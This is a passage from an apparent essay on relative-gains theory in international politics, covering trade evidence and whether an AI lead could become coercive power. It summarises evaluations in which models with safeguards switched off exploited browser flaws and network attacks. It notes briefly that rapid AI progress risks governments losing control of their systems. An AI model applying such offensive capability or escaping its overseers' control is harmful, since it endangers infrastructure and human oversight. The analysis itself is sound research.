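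Preventive war has a different source. The rising side cannot promise to stay generous once it is stronger. Suppose a prize yields 100 in every round, a war permanently settles who gets it, and each side loses 10 once if they fight. A has an even chance of winning now, but from the next round its chance will fall to 0.25. B could try to keep the peace by giving A more today. If two more rounds follow this one, A needs at least 80 today to make waiting as good as fighting. If three more follow, it needs at least 105, which is more than the 100 available. A will therefore attack, although both sides know the odds exactly and both would be better off if B could make that promise.

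A can also prevent the shift in power by refusing the deal, and it loses much less that way than by going to war. Relative gains concerns should therefore ruin many more negotiations than they start wars. But refusing helps only if the shift depends on the deal. If B would develop the technology anyway, A gives up its 10 without preventing the shift.

The technology deal belongs to Powell's remaining group, disputes over things that affect future bargaining power. Fearon's (1997) *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* uses the example of territory. States bargain over land by threatening war, and the land a state gains can strengthen its army in later disputes. A state that concedes land therefore loses more than the land's value, because it will have to face the next demand from a weaker position.

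If the shift in power is the problem, the two states might bargain over it. In the example with a c of 5, A would sign if the deal raised B's chance of winning to no more than 0.65. B might accept a ban on military uses of the technology, checked by inspectors, and both would gain. But B could expel the inspectors once it had the technology, so the ban helps most if breaking it is slow and visible and A can respond before the odds have moved far. Such a ban is harder to write for a technology whose civilian and military versions are nearly the same.

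### When a longer future makes conflict more likely

Neoliberals expect concern for the future to deter cheating. Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas reached nearly the opposite result in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (2000). In their model, well-informed rivals have good short-term reasons to settle, but winning a conflict weakens the opponent in the future. The rewards of victory compound over time, so fighting can become more attractive the more the two sides care about the future.

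A small calculation shows how this can happen. Two equal states split a prize that yields 100 in every round, and each has to spend 2 a round on arms to deter the other. In a war, each would lose 20 once, and the winner would take the whole prize and no longer need arms. Each has an even chance of winning, so it expects 50 a round from the prize with or without a war. If p is the chance of another round, the expected number of rounds, including the present one, is 1/(1 − p). When p is above 0.9, this is more than ten, so each state expects to spend more than 20 on arms in peace and does better by going to war.

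Powell's 2006 article identified a similar mechanism, in which a state compares the cost of deterring an attack with the expected cost of eliminating the threat. The two states could instead save the money they spend on deterrence by disarming together, but each would need to be confident that the other had disarmed. The calculation also assumes that a war can permanently remove a rival at a modest cost, which is seldom true between large states.

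Trade can raise similar fears between states that may never go to war. In *Prudence versus Predation and the Gains from Trade* (2022), Garfinkel, Constantinos Syropoulos and Thomas Zylkin modelled two countries of unequal size that may come into conflict later. Each divides its income between current consumption, productive investment and arms. Trade raises both countries' incomes, but the smaller country gains relatively more and spends a larger share of its gain on arms. If the size gap is large enough, the larger country may do better by not trading, even though trade would make it richer today.

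This result depends on the size of the two countries and on how likely they think a conflict is, and we cannot learn from a model alone how often real governments face these conditions. In the model, the stronger side can also fear relative gains. The larger country refuses to trade because trade would help a smaller rival catch up. The United States believes it is in this position when it restricts exports of advanced chips to China.

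### What makes force cheap or expensive

So far c has been a single number, but war may cost the two sides different amounts. The threshold depends on B's cost, because B makes the threat. If B's chance of winning has risen to 0.75 and a war would cost each side 40, A can ignore B's advantage. If a new weapon then cuts B's cost to 5 and leaves A's at 40, B can demand 70. A state can therefore tolerate a larger gain by its partner if it can raise the partner's cost of attacking, whether by building defences, finding allies or threatening to retaliate. A gain that weakens those protections is dangerous even if it does not otherwise strengthen the partner's army.

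This is why the balance between offence and defence matters to the debate. The usual view is that wars are more likely when attackers have the advantage, because attacks succeed more often and each side has more reason to strike first. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) questions whether a greater offensive advantage always leaves states worse off, drawing on cases from the wars among rival states in ancient China and feudal Japan to the two world wars. Another case is the Federalist Papers, which argued for a union by warning that separate American states would come to fight one another. If no state can protect itself alone, a common authority becomes more attractive, and it could enforce promises that states cannot enforce under anarchy, although great powers have rarely accepted one.

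Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for a simple version of Powell's argument. Robert Jervis's *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) argued that military victory becomes impossible when each side can destroy the other even after absorbing an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union still bargained at length over numbers of missiles and bombers, although they should have cared little about each other's gains if c was that large. They did so partly because they could still use force in ways that seemed unlikely to end in nuclear war, including through allies and clients. Each also feared that the other might find a way to destroy its weapons in a first strike, which would have lowered the cost of attacking it. Applying Powell's argument therefore requires knowing which kinds of force are usable and whether the agreement itself might change that. The same questions underlie the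 dispute over whether AI could make force usable again between nuclear powers.

### Grieco's reply

Grieco and colleagues did not fully settle the question in their 1993 exchange. Grieco called Powell's model constructive but argued that it left out other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Powell replied by discussing what can be learned from different assumptions about states' preferences and constraints.

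Grieco's objection is strongest where a partner can do harm without an army. Suppose that the technology deal leaves A dependent on parts that only B can make. War between them may be unthinkable, but B could threaten to stop the supply. If a cut-off would reduce A's payoff by 30 and B's by only 5, and A believed the threat, A might give up far more than the 10 it had gained from the deal. A still cares only about its own payoff, and the argument has the same form as before, with an embargo in place of a war. Measuring only the usability of force will therefore understate how much states worry about a partner's gains, especially in fields such as chips or rare earths, where a few countries control the supply.

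Other possible sources of concern about relative gains are harder to tie to coercion. A government may want to be first for prestige, or may fear how voters will react to a deal that appears to benefit a rival more. Grieco also expected a state to be more sensitive to relative gains if its relative power had been falling. That sensitivity might reflect a real military danger or only a habit of resentment. Motives such as prestige would keep k above zero even when fighting and embargoes were both too damaging to threaten.

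Powell's explanation is open to the same criticism he made of Grieco's. Nobody observes c directly before a war, so an analyst who knows that a deal failed can always suppose that c was low, just as one can always suppose a large k. But an analyst can at least estimate the cost of fighting before knowing whether the deal succeeded, using independent evidence such as the weapons each side has, the ground an attacker would have to cross and the destruction in recent wars. To tell the two accounts apart, one would need to find cases in which neither side could usefully threaten the other and check whether governments still gave up gains of their own to hold a partner back.

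## What trade, alliances and experiments show

Trade among the Western allies comes close to testing Powell's account against Grieco's. By the 1970s, nobody seriously expected the United States, Western Europe and Japan to fight one another. If states worry about relative gains because force might be used against them, as Powell argued, these governments should have judged trade deals by their own gains. Grieco expected some concern about relative gains to remain even between allies.

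### Disputes among allies

In *Cooperation among Nations* (1990), Grieco studied the codes on non-tariff barriers that came out of the Tokyo Round, the world trade talks that ended in 1979. These barriers are obstacles to imports other than import taxes. The codes included rules on technical standards, dumping, subsidies, government purchasing and customs valuation, which is how officials work out the price on which an importer pays duty. Grieco examined how well the United States and the European Community kept to the codes between 1980 and 1987, how they settled disputes, and whether they managed to strengthen the rules.

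The codes make a good comparison because the partners, institution and period were the same but the results differed. Neoliberals had reason to expect all the codes to succeed, since a few large traders dominated the talks, met regularly in committees and could take complaints to panels. The customs rules worked fairly well, but the United States and the Community fought over subsidies and made slow progress on opening government contracts to foreign suppliers. Grieco argued that the Community held back where it feared the United States would gain more from stronger rules.

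Lobbying would produce much the same ranking of the codes. Few firms depend on an unusual way of valuing imports, but subsidised steelmakers and the suppliers of state telephone monopolies knew what they would lose. If Grieco's reading is right, the codes are evidence against Powell, because the Community had no reason to fear American military force. But they are weak evidence about relative gains if lobbying explains the outcome.

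Michael Mastanduno (1991), in *Do Relative Gains Matter?*, turned to American policy towards Japan in the late 1980s. Japan relied on the United States for its defence but was catching up with it in high technology. Mastanduno compared three industries:

- **Aircraft.** Japan wanted to develop its own fighter, the FS-X. In 1988 the two governments agreed to develop one together, starting from the American F-16. Members of Congress complained that Japan would use American know-how to build up its aircraft industry, and in 1989 the Bush administration reopened the deal. It obtained about 40 per cent of the production work for American firms and held back some of the aircraft's software.
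- **Satellites.** The United States used the threat of trade sanctions to challenge Japan's practice of favouring its own manufacturers for government orders. Japan opened much of this market in 1990.
- **High-definition television.** The administration rejected calls for a large programme of federal support, mainly because senior officials opposed industrial policy.

Mastanduno found concern about relative gains in the policy debates, but it affected the government's actions on aircraft and satellites more than on television. The sample is small, covering one partner during a few years of unusual trade tension.

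The evidence from aircraft and satellites is also ambiguous because in both cases the United States asked for more instead of withdrawing, as a government that cared only about its own gains would also have done. Moreover, some industries have room for only a few producers, because costs fall steeply as output grows. A new Japanese aircraft maker could therefore have reduced the future earnings of American firms without making Japan any more dangerous. Liberman made this objection to earlier studies in general, arguing that they overstated the importance of relative gains because they did not separate policies meant to protect security from those meant to protect prosperity.

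A refusal can look the same whatever lies behind it, so the most useful evidence concerns what would have changed the government's mind.

| Why a government refuses a deal | What would change its mind |
|---|---|
| Concern about relative gains | A smaller gain for the partner, even with nothing more for itself |
| Lobbying by an industry that would lose | Protection or money for that industry |
| Fear of cheating | Inspection, or a right to retaliate quickly |
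| Hard bargaining | A larger share for itself, however much the partner gets |

In the FS-X dispute, the demand for production work fits hard bargaining and lobbying by American manufacturers. Withholding the software gave those manufacturers no extra work and mainly limited what Japan learned, so it is better evidence of concern about a partner's progress. But the aim may have been to protect later sales rather than to guard against Japan's armed forces.

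Japan's conduct is hard to explain as a response to military danger. In the mid-1990s it was China's largest source of aid and, apart from Hong Kong, its largest trading partner. Japan was much more guarded about trade and investment with the United States, its most important military ally, and with Western Europe, which posed no military threat. A government that worried about force would have been more careful with China. Japan seems to have worried more about the countries whose firms competed with its own.

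### Trade between future and actual enemies

Liberman looked for relative gains concerns where they should be strongest, in trade between countries that later fought each other. Britain kept its market open to German goods until 1914, although Germany had overtaken it in steel and was building a battle fleet to rival the Royal Navy. The United States sold Japan most of its oil while Japan was fighting in China during the 1930s. It did not seriously restrict exports until 1940, and it cut off the oil when it froze Japanese assets in July 1941. Liberman concluded that relative economic gains are not very important when there are several great powers.

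Besides the fluidity of alliances, Liberman's explanations were that the countries that threaten each other most are likely to have small relative gains from their trade, and that a government has to consider whether an economic conflict would make the threat worse. Japan, for example, attacked Pearl Harbor a little over four months after the American freeze.

Neither case proves that the two governments were right to ignore a rival's gains, since both rivals went to war. Domestic politics also favoured trade in Britain, where voters wanted cheap food and the party associated with tariffs lost heavily in the 1906 election. Lobbying can therefore make a government look less or more concerned about relative gains than it is.

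Powell's argument applies only when states regard war as usable and the deal changes the odds of winning. All these states regarded war as usable, so both cases seem to contradict him, but a deal hardly changes the odds if the rival could buy the same goods elsewhere or would use them too late. Germany could have found other markets before 1914. American oil is harder to reconcile with his argument, because Japan had no adequate substitute and its navy depended on fuel.

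*Trade in War*, a study of trade between countries at war with each other, explicitly addresses the question of timing. Britain traded with its enemies until October 1918, weeks before the armistice, and during the Second World War it imported German dyes to keep its textile industry going. India exported steel, iron and coal to Pakistan during their 1965 war. Russian oil and gas kept flowing through Ukrainian pipelines after Russia invaded in 2022.

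The book's explanation is that governments decide product by product. A government bans trade in a product if the enemy could turn it into military strength before the government expects the war to end, and if the state can afford to lose the revenue. At the start of the First World War, Britain expected a short war and banned little beyond the goods that Germany could quickly put to military use. It allowed trade in coal for the first year, although navies still ran on it. In the Second World War, it banned trade in coal with the enemy even though most of the main navies had switched to oil.

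This pattern is the historical evidence that best fits Powell's argument. A gain that arrives after the fighting ends does not change who wins, so a government can let the enemy have it. By the same reasoning, a government would be far more wary of a technology that its rival could put to military use within months.

The theory in *Trade in War* covers only countries that already traded with each other before the war, so it leaves out any pair whose fears had prevented trade altogether. It also depends on neutral countries having the right to trade with both sides. Where they do, a ban on trade with the enemy mostly hurts the country that imposes it, because the enemy can trade with neutrals instead. Britain's 1914 ban on direct trade with Germany went further than the theory predicts, and nationalism explains it better than military need does.

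Statistical evidence weakly supports the same conclusion as the cases. *Sleeping with the Enemy* uses an interrupted time-series model to compare the course of trade before and after war for seven pairs of adversaries since 1870. In most cases, war had no significant effect on trade. With only seven pairs, the model would probably not detect a moderate effect. Trade records are also least reliable in wartime, when some data are missing and goods travel through neutral ports. Scholars who fill the gaps with zeros understate trade.

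### Alliances, and what a gain can buy

Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield (1993), in *Power Politics and International Trade*, used a larger body of data to test whether countries trade more with their allies, covering trade between major powers over eighty years from 1905. They argued that trade has "security externalities" because it makes both partners richer and frees resources for their armed forces. Firms ignore this effect when they trade, but a government can welcome it if the partner is an ally and should worry about it if the partner is an enemy.

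They found that allies traded substantially more with each other, and that the effect was stronger when two powers dominated the world than when there were several. This supports Powell, because military danger appears to reduce trade. It also fits Liberman's cases, both of which come from periods with several great powers. In a bipolar world, a government can be more confident that an ally it enriches will not later join the other side.

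Friendly countries both form alliances and buy from each other, however, so an alliance may not cause the trade that accompanies it. Much of the bipolar evidence also comes from a single rivalry, and the Soviet bloc's planned economies traded little with the West for reasons separate from that rivalry. Western governments did run an embargo through the committee CoCom, but it covered goods of military use and left much ordinary trade alone. This selective embargo fits Powell's argument better than a general fall in trade would.

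Low trade between enemies might also reflect only sanctions or distrust, unless a partner's extra income is large enough to be dangerous. Morrow (1997), in *When Do "Relative Gains" Impede Trade?*, argued that the extra income is seldom dangerous, because the state that gains less can respond by arming. That state is still better off than without trade as long as arming costs less than its total gain from trade.

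Suppose A gains 2 from trade and B gains 4, and B spends a share m of its gain on arms. If A can cancel B's extra arms by spending the same amount, it keeps 2 − 4m, so trade leaves A better off if B spends less than half of its gain on arms. In general, trade hurts A only if B's gain is more than 1/m times A's. The United States spent roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its national income on defence in most years of the Cold War. If B spent 10 per cent of its gain on arms, A would do better by refusing to trade only if B gained more than ten times as much as A.

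Morrow's point changes the outcome of the earlier technology deal example. A refused that deal because it would gain 10 but then lose 20 of the prize to B's threats. If A could restore the balance by spending 6 on arms, it would sign and come out 4 ahead, without losing any of the prize. In Powell's terms, force is no longer usable if the weaker side can afford to respond.

The calculation depends on three assumptions that may not hold. A state planning a war may spend a far larger share of its new income on arms than it spends of its income on average. Defence may be more expensive than attack, and if A must spend 2 to offset each 1 that B spends, the factor of ten falls to five. A must also be able to buy a response in time, which is more plausible for ships than for knowledge that only its partner has. Morrow's result therefore applies better to ordinary trade than to technology that directly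 improves weapons.

Garfinkel and Syropoulos's *Trading with the Enemy* (2017) models two countries that compete for productive resources. In the model, trade reduces each country's incentive to arm for any given level of arms on the other side. If the two have a similar mix of resources, both spend less on conflict and both gain. If their resources differ enough, one of them may arm more once trade begins, and trade may not leave both better off. Relative gains can thus block trade between rivals, but Morrow's calculation suggests that the conditions for this are uncommon with ordinary goods.

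### What Americans want from a trade deal

Survey experiments avoid some of the problems of historical cases, because a researcher can change who gains while leaving everything else the same. David Rousseau (2002) asked students at four American universities, and separately members of the public in Virginia, whether they would support a trade agreement that brought small gains to the United States and major gains to its partner. The partner was chosen at random for each respondent from Russia, China, Japan and Canada. Respondents were more willing to accept the agreement with Russia or Canada than with China or Japan.

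This ranking does not match the military threat each country posed. Russia had the only nuclear arsenal comparable to America's, while Japan was an ally that hosted American troops. Respondents seem to have worried about economic competitors, much as Japan did. The experiment never varied the division of gains, so it measured how people felt about the partner rather than how much the gap mattered to them.

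Richard Herrmann, Philip Tetlock and Matthew Diascro (2001) used twelve scenarios that varied how the gains were divided, whether the partner was an ally or an enemy, and whether it was rich or poor. Respondents most favoured trade restrictions when the United States lost ground to a wealthy enemy. This fits Powell better, since an enemy has a reason to use its gains against the United States and a rich one has the means. However, the enemies were hypothetical, and respondents may have opposed a deal simply because the partner was called an enemy, without weighing the gains.

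Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, surveyed a national random sample of 2,350 Americans. Each person read about a trade policy that created jobs in the United States and eliminated jobs in the partner country, did the reverse, or created jobs in both. The number of jobs also varied. Support was 69 per cent higher when the United States gained. Only 22 per cent favoured a policy under which one American would lose a job and 1,000 people abroad would gain one. One respondent wrote, "Since I'm an American, I favor Americans working."

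People can favor their own country without caring whether it gains more than its partner. To test for concern about relative gains, Mutz and Kim compared the two versions in which the United States gained the same number of jobs and only the partner's outcome differed. Support averaged 2.78 in one and 2.74 in the other on a four-point scale, a difference well within chance. The only people who preferred the partner to lose were those who wanted some groups in society to dominate others and those who had said months earlier that trade helps one country's employment at the expense of the other's. Their wish to beat the partner seems to reflect a general outlook, which is hard to connect with whether force is usable.

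Two opposing effects may have cancelled out in the result for the whole sample. *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* (Yeung and Quek, 2022) pointed out that a policy that destroys jobs abroad improves America's relative position but also makes people feel sorry for those who lose their jobs. Yeung and Quek separated the two motives in an online experiment with 1,733 Americans in August 2018, as the United States and China were imposing tariffs on each other.

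Half of the scenarios proposed removing import limits, which would benefit both countries, and half proposed imposing limits, which would help Americans and hurt the partner. The partner was either China or an unnamed "Country X". Some respondents also read that the partner's citizens would gain significantly more than Americans if limits were removed, or lose significantly more than Americans gained if limits were imposed. Everyone then rated the policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 6 (strongly favour).

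| Policy | Partner | Without the extra sentence | With it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove limits (both gain) | China | 4.40 | 3.69 | −0.71 |
| Remove limits (both gain) | Country X | 4.89 | 4.59 | −0.29 |
| Impose limits (partner loses) | China | 3.39 | 2.82 | −0.57 |
| Impose limits (partner loses) | Country X | 3.38 | 2.58 | −0.80 |

People liked a deal less when they learned that China would gain more from it, but their average rating stayed above 3, the neutral point. The drop was more than twice as large for China as for Country X, which is consistent with concern about a rival. But the difference between the two drops is 0.42 with a standard error of about 0.26, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in about one in ten experiments.

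Support for import limits fell when the limits hurt the partner more, even when the partner was China. Anyone who simply wanted the largest possible lead should have preferred those limits. The drop might also reflect fear of harsher retaliation, which Yeung and Quek counted separately when they asked respondents to explain their answers. They concluded that many people did not want to do well at a foreigner's direct expense. Respondents disliked being overtaken but did not want to push the other side down, so their answers fit Grieco's description of states better than they fit the formula, which also rewards a lead.

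Part of the dislike of falling behind may be a sense of fairness. In *Fair Share?*, Ryan Brutger and Brian Rathbun (2021) argued from their experiments that Americans judge trade agreements partly by whether the division seems fair. Fairness can mean an equal split, or shares that match what each side contributes. Concerns about fairness and about relative gains both lead people to object when a partner gains more. But when the United States gains more, an American who wants equal shares should like the deal less, while one who wants to be ahead should like it better.

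Fairness also means different things to different people. *Fairness according to Whom?* (2025), a study of Black and White Americans, argues that Black Americans have a distinct view of political fairness and that it affects their attitudes to trade. An average of American opinion therefore combines several standards, and people could apply a different one if politicians described a deal differently.

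### From opinion to policy

Respondents in these experiments judged the incomes or jobs of citizens, knew the outcome for certain, and lost nothing by answering generously. A government deciding whether to sign has to consider how soon the partner could turn its gain into military power, whether the partner would break its word, and how much it would cost to respond. It may also have intelligence that the public never sees. The size of a drop in support for a deal with China therefore does not show whether the deal would endanger the United States.

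Public preferences still affect policy because leaders depend on voters and legislators. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators voting, so a minority that wants to do better than a partner could block a deal that most people accept. The FS-X agreement ran into trouble in Congress after the American and Japanese governments had settled it. When a leader refuses a deal for fear of voters or senators, an observer could easily think the refusal was based on a judgement about the use of force.

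The experiments also concern trade, which usually makes both sides richer, whereas limits on weapons or AI would require both countries to give something up in return for less danger. The results may not carry over to such limits, because voters who tolerate a rival's larger income could be much less willing to accept its lead in a technology they fear.

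## Whether an AI lead can be turned into usable power

On Powell's argument, a government has reason to fear a rival's lead in AI only if the rival could use it to take something, though voters may fear the lead regardless. In the example with a prize of 100, whether B could do so depended on how much its gain raised its chance of winning a war and on what a war would cost it (c). An AI lead could raise B's chance of winning, lower its cost of war, or do neither, so a country can have the best models in the world and still be unable to coerce anyone with them.

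Those who expect more from a lead think it could bring a decisive advantage, meaning enough power to impose terms on rivals. That power might come from cyber operations, conventional weapons, an attack on a rival's nuclear forces, economic growth or faster AI research. How much power each could provide depends partly on the size of the lead and how long it lasts.

### How large the lead is

Analysts usually measure the lead in months, as the time since an American model first matched the best Chinese model's current score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) applies this method to open-weight models, using an index that puts old and new models on one scale. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when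 Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so each model's lag is shortest on its release day.

Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one index. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre for AI, ran its own set of tests on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

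| Source | Models compared | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, in The Decoder | Open models and the frontier | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in early 2025 |
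| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best public closed model | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

The real lead may be longer, because American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret. According to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), it had shrunk to 2.7 per cent, from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in May 2023. The figure depends heavily on the test. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 8 per cent below the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, on the Artificial Analysis index that Raschka used, but 28 per cent below on a harder index from the same company (47 points against 65).

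Qi Ruifeng (祁瑞峰, 2026), an AI entrepreneur, notes in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") that Kimi fell from fourth to twelfth on Artificial Analysis's index after it was made harder in late October with real software engineering, research tasks and more unpublished tests. Qi thinks the new tests exposed a gap that the old ones had missed.

### How fast advances spread

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that AI leads are brief because software spreads easily, citing a fall in the gap between American and Chinese systems from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Abiri therefore argues that it makes little sense for governments to drop safety rules to stay ahead if the advantage disappears within months.

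Yet the United States has stayed ahead. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Each advance reached Chinese developers within months, but by then American developers had made another. Abiri is therefore right about single advances, but the American lead has lasted for years. Powell's argument depends on how much the leader can do with an advance before anyone else has it.

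Some of the spread comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The paper also warns that distillation can bring a model's benchmark scores close to the original's without reproducing all of the original's behaviour. If so, the months in the table understate the lead.

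Chinese developers also improve through their own work. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) found that developers improve most in the capabilities where their previous model lagged, and found no evidence that a stronger rival speeds this up. How much of Chinese developers' progress comes from copying affects how long the lead would last if American companies stopped the copying, as Qi thinks they are trying to do. It also affects how the gap would change if the United States slowed down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) consider that change more important than the gap's present size.

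### Cyber operations

A model that finds and exploits flaws in software could let a government enter a rival's networks and threaten its power grid, banks or military communications. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang describe a hypothetical cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a state's critical infrastructure.

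The American lead is clearest in cyber capabilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) compared Kimi K3, an earlier Kimi model, with the strongest American models, whose safeguards the testers had switched off. In one test, the models had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into working attacks. The American models gained full control in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the American models reached step 28.5 on average and Kimi K3 step 17.

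That month, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which creates the visible part of websites. A follower can therefore catch up in a commercial skill while still far behind in one that a state could use for coercion.

AI hacking abilities change quickly. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) cites UK AISI's finding that Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved about 73 per cent of expert-level hacking challenges that no model could finish before April 2025. For a few months, the owner of such a model might know of weaknesses in a rival's systems that the rival could not find.

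However, the attack could coerce a rival only if it worked against actively defended networks and did lasting damage. The simulated company network had no defenders, and its designers had built in a path for the attacker. Defenders can also use strong models to find flaws first. An attacker can hardly prove that it has such a weapon without revealing the flaw it exploits, which the rival could then repair. Even a successful attack might bring retaliation by other means, including missiles. Cyber operations look more useful for spying and for disruption at the start of a war than for forcing concessions from a large state in peacetime.

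### Conventional forces

AI could help design better weapons, choose targets faster and let one operator direct many drones. Hendrycks and colleagues call the possible result "subnuclear dominance", the power to subdue opponents without disturbing the nuclear balance.

To turn an AI lead into usable power, the leader would have to put its advances into large numbers of weapons before the follower had similar software. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt in *Against racing to AGI* that this would happen quickly. They draw on Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's work on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons.

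In Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat in which every weapon can fire at any enemy, a force's strength is the effectiveness of each weapon times the square of the number of weapons. If the follower has twice as many drones, the leader's drones must be four times as effective to match them. According to The Next Web's account of the Stanford index, China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, so the country that is behind in models may well be ahead in factories.

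Software updates can improve weapons without any new manufacturing. A better targeting program could reach thousands of existing drones in days, so a lead of a few months might matter most for such updates, if the armed forces trusted the program enough to install it. But the lagging state could capture a drone, copy its tactics or jam its sensors.

### A rival's nuclear deterrent

Secure nuclear forces keep the cost of war, c, very high, so an AI lead would be most valuable if it could remove the threat of retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might reveal the positions of submarines, locate mobile launchers or make a missile defence good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. They call the result a "strategic monopoly".

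The attacker would need nearly perfect results to escape retaliation. Suppose the rival has 50 mobile launchers with one missile each, and the attacker has a 0.95 chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. At 0.99 per launcher, it is about 61 per cent. Adding a missile defence that stops nine out of ten surviving missiles would raise the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation from 61 to about 95 per cent.

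This calculation assumes that each failure is independent. If the attacker has misjudged something basic, such as how well it can track submarines, that one error will let many missiles survive, and it cannot rehearse the whole attack to check. The rival can also build more launchers. Having 200 instead of 50 raises the chance that at least one missile gets through both systems from 5 to 18 per cent, and decoys would raise it further. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite James Fearon's argument that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome such countermeasures.

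A government that fears for its deterrent may act before anyone knows whether the fear is justified. Rendall and colleagues expect such fears to make states quicker to fire in a crisis, and think that a weaker state might hand launch decisions to a machine, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. An AI lead could increase the danger of war without giving the leading state any usable power.

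### Economic growth

Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI agents to take over much of the work that people do, so a country's AI chips would act as an additional workforce. If this made the country richer, it could buy more weapons and withhold more from others.

The value of a lead of a few months depends on how fast AI makes economies grow and whether the follower makes the same transition. Suppose two equal economies grow at 3 per cent a year until AI raises growth to 30 per cent, and the follower's growth rises six months after the leader's. The leader gets 12 per cent ahead and stays there, since both economies then grow at the same rate. If the follower never made the transition, the leader's economy would be about three times as large after five years. If AI instead made output rise tenfold in a year, a six-month lead would be enough to make the leader's economy about three times as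 large.

No large economy has sustained growth of even 30 per cent. Sceptics whom Rendall and colleagues cite, including Fearon, point out that new ideas still have to go through procurement and production. But in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

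A follower is most likely to miss the transition if it cannot get enough chips. The Stanford index puts private AI investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, although the Chinese figure leaves out much state funding. Growth also gives a rival more warning than the other routes do. As Morrow argued about trade, a state that sees its rival getting richer can often afford to arm in response.

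### Faster AI research

If AI systems did most AI research, the leader's better models would speed up its work on the next ones. Measuring the lead in months can hide this effect. A leader that was six months ahead and did research ten times as fast as today would make five years of progress, at today's speed, in those six months. If the follower later went through each stage just as fast, the lead would still be six months, but the gap in capability would be ten times as large as at today's speed. The larger gap would strengthen every other way of turning a lead into power, from finding software flaws to designing weapons.

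To turn an AI lead into usable power, the leader would have to avoid running short of chips or ideas, and its rival would have to be unable to keep up. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower that copies nothing needs 71 per cent of the leader's research capacity to keep pace, which could mean only half the leader's computing power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that returns to computing power and data may diminish, which would make it easier to catch up than to push ahead. They concede that better algorithms might escape this limit.

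A rival could also steal the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where only level 5 would reliably keep out the best-resourced state spies. The thief would still need chips and skilled staff to run the model and improve it. Finally, a lead is useful only to a government that controls its AI systems, and rapid progress makes losing control more likely.

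Qi suspects the gap widened in the second half of 2026 partly because AI was contributing more to its own development. Rendall and colleagues think coding agents may already show the early stages of this process. But harder tests or an ordinary difference in release dates could just as well have widened the measured gap.

### Whether a lead could be decisive

Hendrycks and colleagues think a country that alone had superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, might overwhelm others as the conquistadors did the Aztecs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this comparison assumes a large gap. In their illustration, a country at level 30 of AI capability might dominate a rival at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. Either view could be right, depending on how many levels the leader gains in the months before the follower catches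 up. That may be only a few levels at today's pace of progress, but it could be many more if progress were ten times faster.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model two states deciding whether to race on AI. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Because they doubt that an AI lead would give a state a decisive advantage, they lower the lone racer's payoff to 3, so a state no longer gains by racing when its rival holds back.

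Leaving the rival's payoff at 0 is hard to reconcile with the argument that a lead gives the winner less power than people expect, because the loser should then also suffer less. The payoff when both states race is only 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, so if being left behind were worth more than 1, restraint would be the better choice even against a rival that raced.

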